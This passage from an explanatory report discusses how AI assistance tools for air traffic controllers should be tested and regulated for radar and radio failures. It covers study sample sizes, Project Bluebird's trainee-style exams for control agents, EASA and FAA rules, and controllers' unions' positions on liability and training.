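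After losing radar, controllers do much of their work by talking, so the simulation needs people to play pilots who interrupt each other and refuse instructions to turn, and someone to play the next sector's controller. The participants should be licensed controllers who still handle traffic. They should practise with the tool until the time they take to accept or reject a suggestion stops falling, and practise equally in the same sector without it, so that differences in practice don't affect the results.

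Researchers should record peak workload, the closest distances between aircraft, and how many pairs would lose separation if the controller gave no further instructions. They should also measure how long the controller takes to recover, meaning to account for every aircraft and answer calls as quickly as before.

### What four controllers can show

The CODA project's *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024) reasonably describes its sample of four controllers as adequate for judging whether an early concept was viable but "low for statistical significance".

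Suppose a tool changes controllers' workload ratings by differing amounts, with a standard deviation of 1 point. With four controllers, the average change has to reach about 1.6 points to be statistically significant. The true effect has to be larger still for the study to have a good chance of finding it:

| Controllers | Smallest true change that the study has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|
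| 4 | 2.1 points |
| 12 | 0.9 points |
| 24 | 0.6 points |

A study of four controllers could therefore miss the 1-point benefit in normal traffic, so a "not significant" result would not mean the tool had no effect. Detecting the 0.3-point benefit during the failure would take about 90 controllers, although a centre might reasonably decide that such a small benefit was not worth having.

Small studies provide even less evidence about rare events. If four controllers each handle one failure without losing separation, the true rate of separation losses could still be slightly over half. With 24 controllers and no losses, it could still be as high as about 12%. The test should therefore record close calls and unsafe plans as well as actual losses of separation.

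A study with four controllers is a good way to find design faults and improve a tool before a larger trial, but it is a poor basis for approving the tool. A confusing symbol that troubles half of all controllers has a 94% chance of troubling at least one of the four. A fault that affects one controller in ten has only a 34% chance of appearing.

CODA's plan was also limited because it set all of its objectives for the final test in "nominal conditions", meaning normal operations. The project also planned to take its comparison runs from an exercise five months earlier with two controllers. If it followed that plan, the reduction in conflicts it reported could be partly due to differences between the controllers, not only to the assistant.

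Other studies have different limitations. In NASA's Atlanta simulation, the order of the runs may have affected the results, and the retired controllers who took part knew what kind of errors to expect. The 2025 experiment on returning to manual control used students, who had no professional habits to rely on, and exposed them to frequent failures.

Announcing a failure can bias a test in either direction. If controllers normally need 40 seconds to notice a frozen display, an announcement removes that delay. The results then understate the benefit of a tool that shortens the delay by marking old data, and the harm of a tool that lengthens it by making controllers less attentive.

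### Examining software like a trainee

Project Bluebird has tested its agents with the examinations that NATS gives to human trainees. Carvell and colleagues adapted these from the five-month basic course for new NATS trainees. British regulations determine what the course must cover, and NATS assesses 39 of its objectives in practical exercises. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped decide which objectives to apply to software. The researchers call the result Machine Basic Training.

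Each agent takes three 30-minute examinations in a simulated copy of the course's fictional sector. Developers can practise on about 30 other exercises but cannot see the examinations beforehand. An instructor watches each run and grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and marks each subject satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in every subject to pass.

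The researchers also checked whether instructors agreed with each other. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and overall agreement was 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Both are well above chance, and instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees. They could still disagree about a borderline run, so it is sensible for an assessor to weigh several reports.

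Neither agent has passed:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths. Hawk improved after its developers made it identify conflicts earlier and prioritise getting aircraft to their agreed exit heights. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three examinations, so part of the improvement may have come from developers reading the assessors' comments on the same exercises.

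The safety failures are the most relevant result for degraded operations. The assessors recorded no losses of separation by either agent, but they failed both agents because some aircraft would have stayed apart only if everything went as expected. Such plans become dangerous when the radio fails. For Hawk, the assessors noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

However, Machine Basic Training excludes communication and human factors. Agents send instructions directly to the simulator, and agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance. The agents do not have to confirm aircraft identities, hand aircraft over by radar, or negotiate with another sector to resolve conflicts. Several of these tasks take more work during a failure.

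The examinations also test software performing basic control alone, so they cannot show whether an agent would reduce a controller's workload. An agent that passed would have met only part of the standard for a trainee's first course, and a licence requires much more. Adding examinations with a radio or radar failure would be a useful next step, since instructors already grade whether plans would still work after one.

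### European rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies aviation AI into levels by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026) summarised these levels for Asian and Pacific regulators in September. The examples here are illustrative and are not EASA's own classifications.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no direct link to a user or a decision | Sorting recorded traffic data |
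| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting a height for BAW123 |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Taking over a routine task unless the controller vetoes it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Separating night traffic by itself |

The agency published detailed guidance for levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In it, EASA includes loss of data, interference, extreme weather and system failures among abnormal conditions. Several of its objectives would affect a tool's design for a radar failure:

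| EASA's objective | What it could mean for the controller |
|---|---|
| Diagnose a failure and explain its effects | The tool reports that it is running but that its position for AEU666 is old |
| Warn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act | The warning comes before the tool's suggestions become unusable |
| Propose a way round the failure | The tool points to a manual procedure and shows when service should return |
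| Match the detail and form of messages to the situation | A few words appear on screen while the radio is busy, with details later |
| Reduce any remaining risk, for example with a conventional backup or an off switch | Ordinary conflict alerts continue, and the controller can silence the AI |

These are sensible aims, but the human-factors objectives set no limit on workload and no minimum number of test participants. One of them could also add work. EASA wants any system that collaborates closely with people to detect poor decisions in urgent situations and alert the user, perhaps using signs of stress in the voice. During a failure, controllers deliberately choose wide gaps and simple routes. Software designed for efficient routes might flag these choices as mistakes and interrupt the controller while they are handling the failure.

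EASA's 2026 paper comes closer to requiring a four-condition test. It suggests regulators ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", and whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough.

Binding rules are still in development. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes as covering levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance in June, with comments open until 12 August. The draft extends to level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning.

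The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to air traffic control mostly indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law so that new aviation rules on safety-related AI must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. The Act's requirements include human oversight, with the ability to override or stop the system. They also include resilience to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through backups or fail-safe plans. They set no workload limit, so aviation regulators will have to decide what a controller can reasonably oversee during an outage.

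### The American approach

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control, so it largely approves its own tools. A separate office within the agency oversees the safety of the branch that operates the control centres. Before changing a system, that branch has to identify hazards, including those from equipment failures, and decide how to control them. Facilities also keep contingency plans for equipment outages. The FAA's design standards cover workload.

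The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is lower. It also distinguishes software that finishes learning before it enters service from software that continues to learn in use. The first kind is easier to test because controllers use the same version that researchers tested. The roadmap sets out principles, whereas EASA's guidance gives developers a long list of objectives to meet.

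The American process can be thorough, but outsiders struggle to judge it unless the FAA publishes its results, including how each tool performed in simulated failures and how many controllers took part.

### What controllers' organisations want

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) wants AI to support controllers' decisions and never replace them. Its policy, quoted in IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), is that controllers should always be able to manage their airspace safely if the tools fail. IFATCA also opposes raising total workload without proof that people and automation together can handle abnormal events, which is a stricter standard than showing lower workload on a normal day.

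EASA and IFATCA agree that AI should be centred on people, but EASA's draft guidance for level 3 AI allows operations that IFATCA's policy would rule out. This disagreement matters less for the tools closest to deployment, because most of them leave separation to the controller.

Liability is harder to settle. IFATCA says controllers should not be responsible when a system's advice for resolving a conflict leads to a loss of separation, or when they had no way to check false data. It accepts that national law will decide who is liable, and expects that a controller who rejects optional advice and then loses separation would probably be blamed.

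If so, accepting a suggestion would be legally safer than rejecting it, even when the controller had good reason to doubt it. This incentive would be most harmful during a failure, when bad suggestions are more likely. Authorities could reduce it by protecting controllers who reasonably reject suggestions and by recording what the controller could see at the time. EASA's 2026 paper lists responsibility under advanced automation as a question for regulators but gives no answer.

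IFATCA also wants controllers to be free not to use a tool until liability for its use is clear. Providers would find this difficult to allow in a sector whose traffic limit assumes that every controller uses the tool.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the American controllers' union, takes a similar position on authority, as its president made clear when discussing the FAA's route-planning tool. Personal liability is less of a concern for American controllers because accident victims generally have to sue the federal government instead of its employees.

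NATCA has also pressed for a role in designing new systems. The FAA finished installing its current en route computer system in 2015, more than four years late, after software problems at the first sites. The union blamed some of the problems on the agency's failure to involve controllers early enough, and controllers later helped fix them. It would be good to involve controllers in simulated failures, since they know which workarounds their colleagues will try.

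NATCA has campaigned for more hiring, and a 2024 law required the FAA to hire as many new controllers as it could train. Some organisations hope technology can also ease staff shortages. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents a "digital controller" intended to let one person work a position. IFATCA warns that replacing one member of a team with an assistant would reduce the exchanges that keep controllers engaged. The planning controller also makes many of the calls when equipment fails, so a fair test of single-controller work would compare one controller using the assistant with a normal two-person team during an outage.

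Another proposal would license controllers for a particular computer system and rely on it to supply much of the local knowledge they now learn. That would make it easier to move staff between sectors. IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) opposes licences based solely on such systems, because controllers need to know local routes, terrain and trouble spots when the technology fails. This is a strong objection for degraded operations, because controllers who depend on the computer for local knowledge would lose access to it if the computer failed.

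### Training for failures

The International Civil Aviation Organization's framework for controllers' skills already covers degraded operations. Controllers should detect that equipment has degraded, assess the effect, follow the procedure, and devise a solution if there is no procedure. AI support makes degradation harder to detect and assess, because a tool can keep producing plausible suggestions from bad data.

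IFATCA says controllers currently receive no formal training in AI. It wants them to learn to recognise and correct a tool's mistakes, not to program. It also says they need a way to disable automation when it fails. EASA's guidance calls for training in how to respond when a system indicates that it is outside the conditions it was designed for, or has low confidence in its output.

A useful exercise would combine these skills by degrading the tool's data without warning the controller. The controller would have to notice, decide which suggestions to ignore, switch the tool off if necessary, and continue by hand while a colleague restricted traffic. IFATCA recommends refresher training at least once a year, and centres could run the exercise then.

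Managers could also use the results of annual exercises to set the traffic limit for a failure. IFATCA argues that if controllers' skills fade because a provider has not trained them to work without a tool, traffic after a failure should be reduced to the level they can now handle. Suppose a centre's controllers could once manage 38 aircraft an hour without the tool, but the exercises show they can now manage only 32. Managers should plan for 32 until further training restores the lost capacity.
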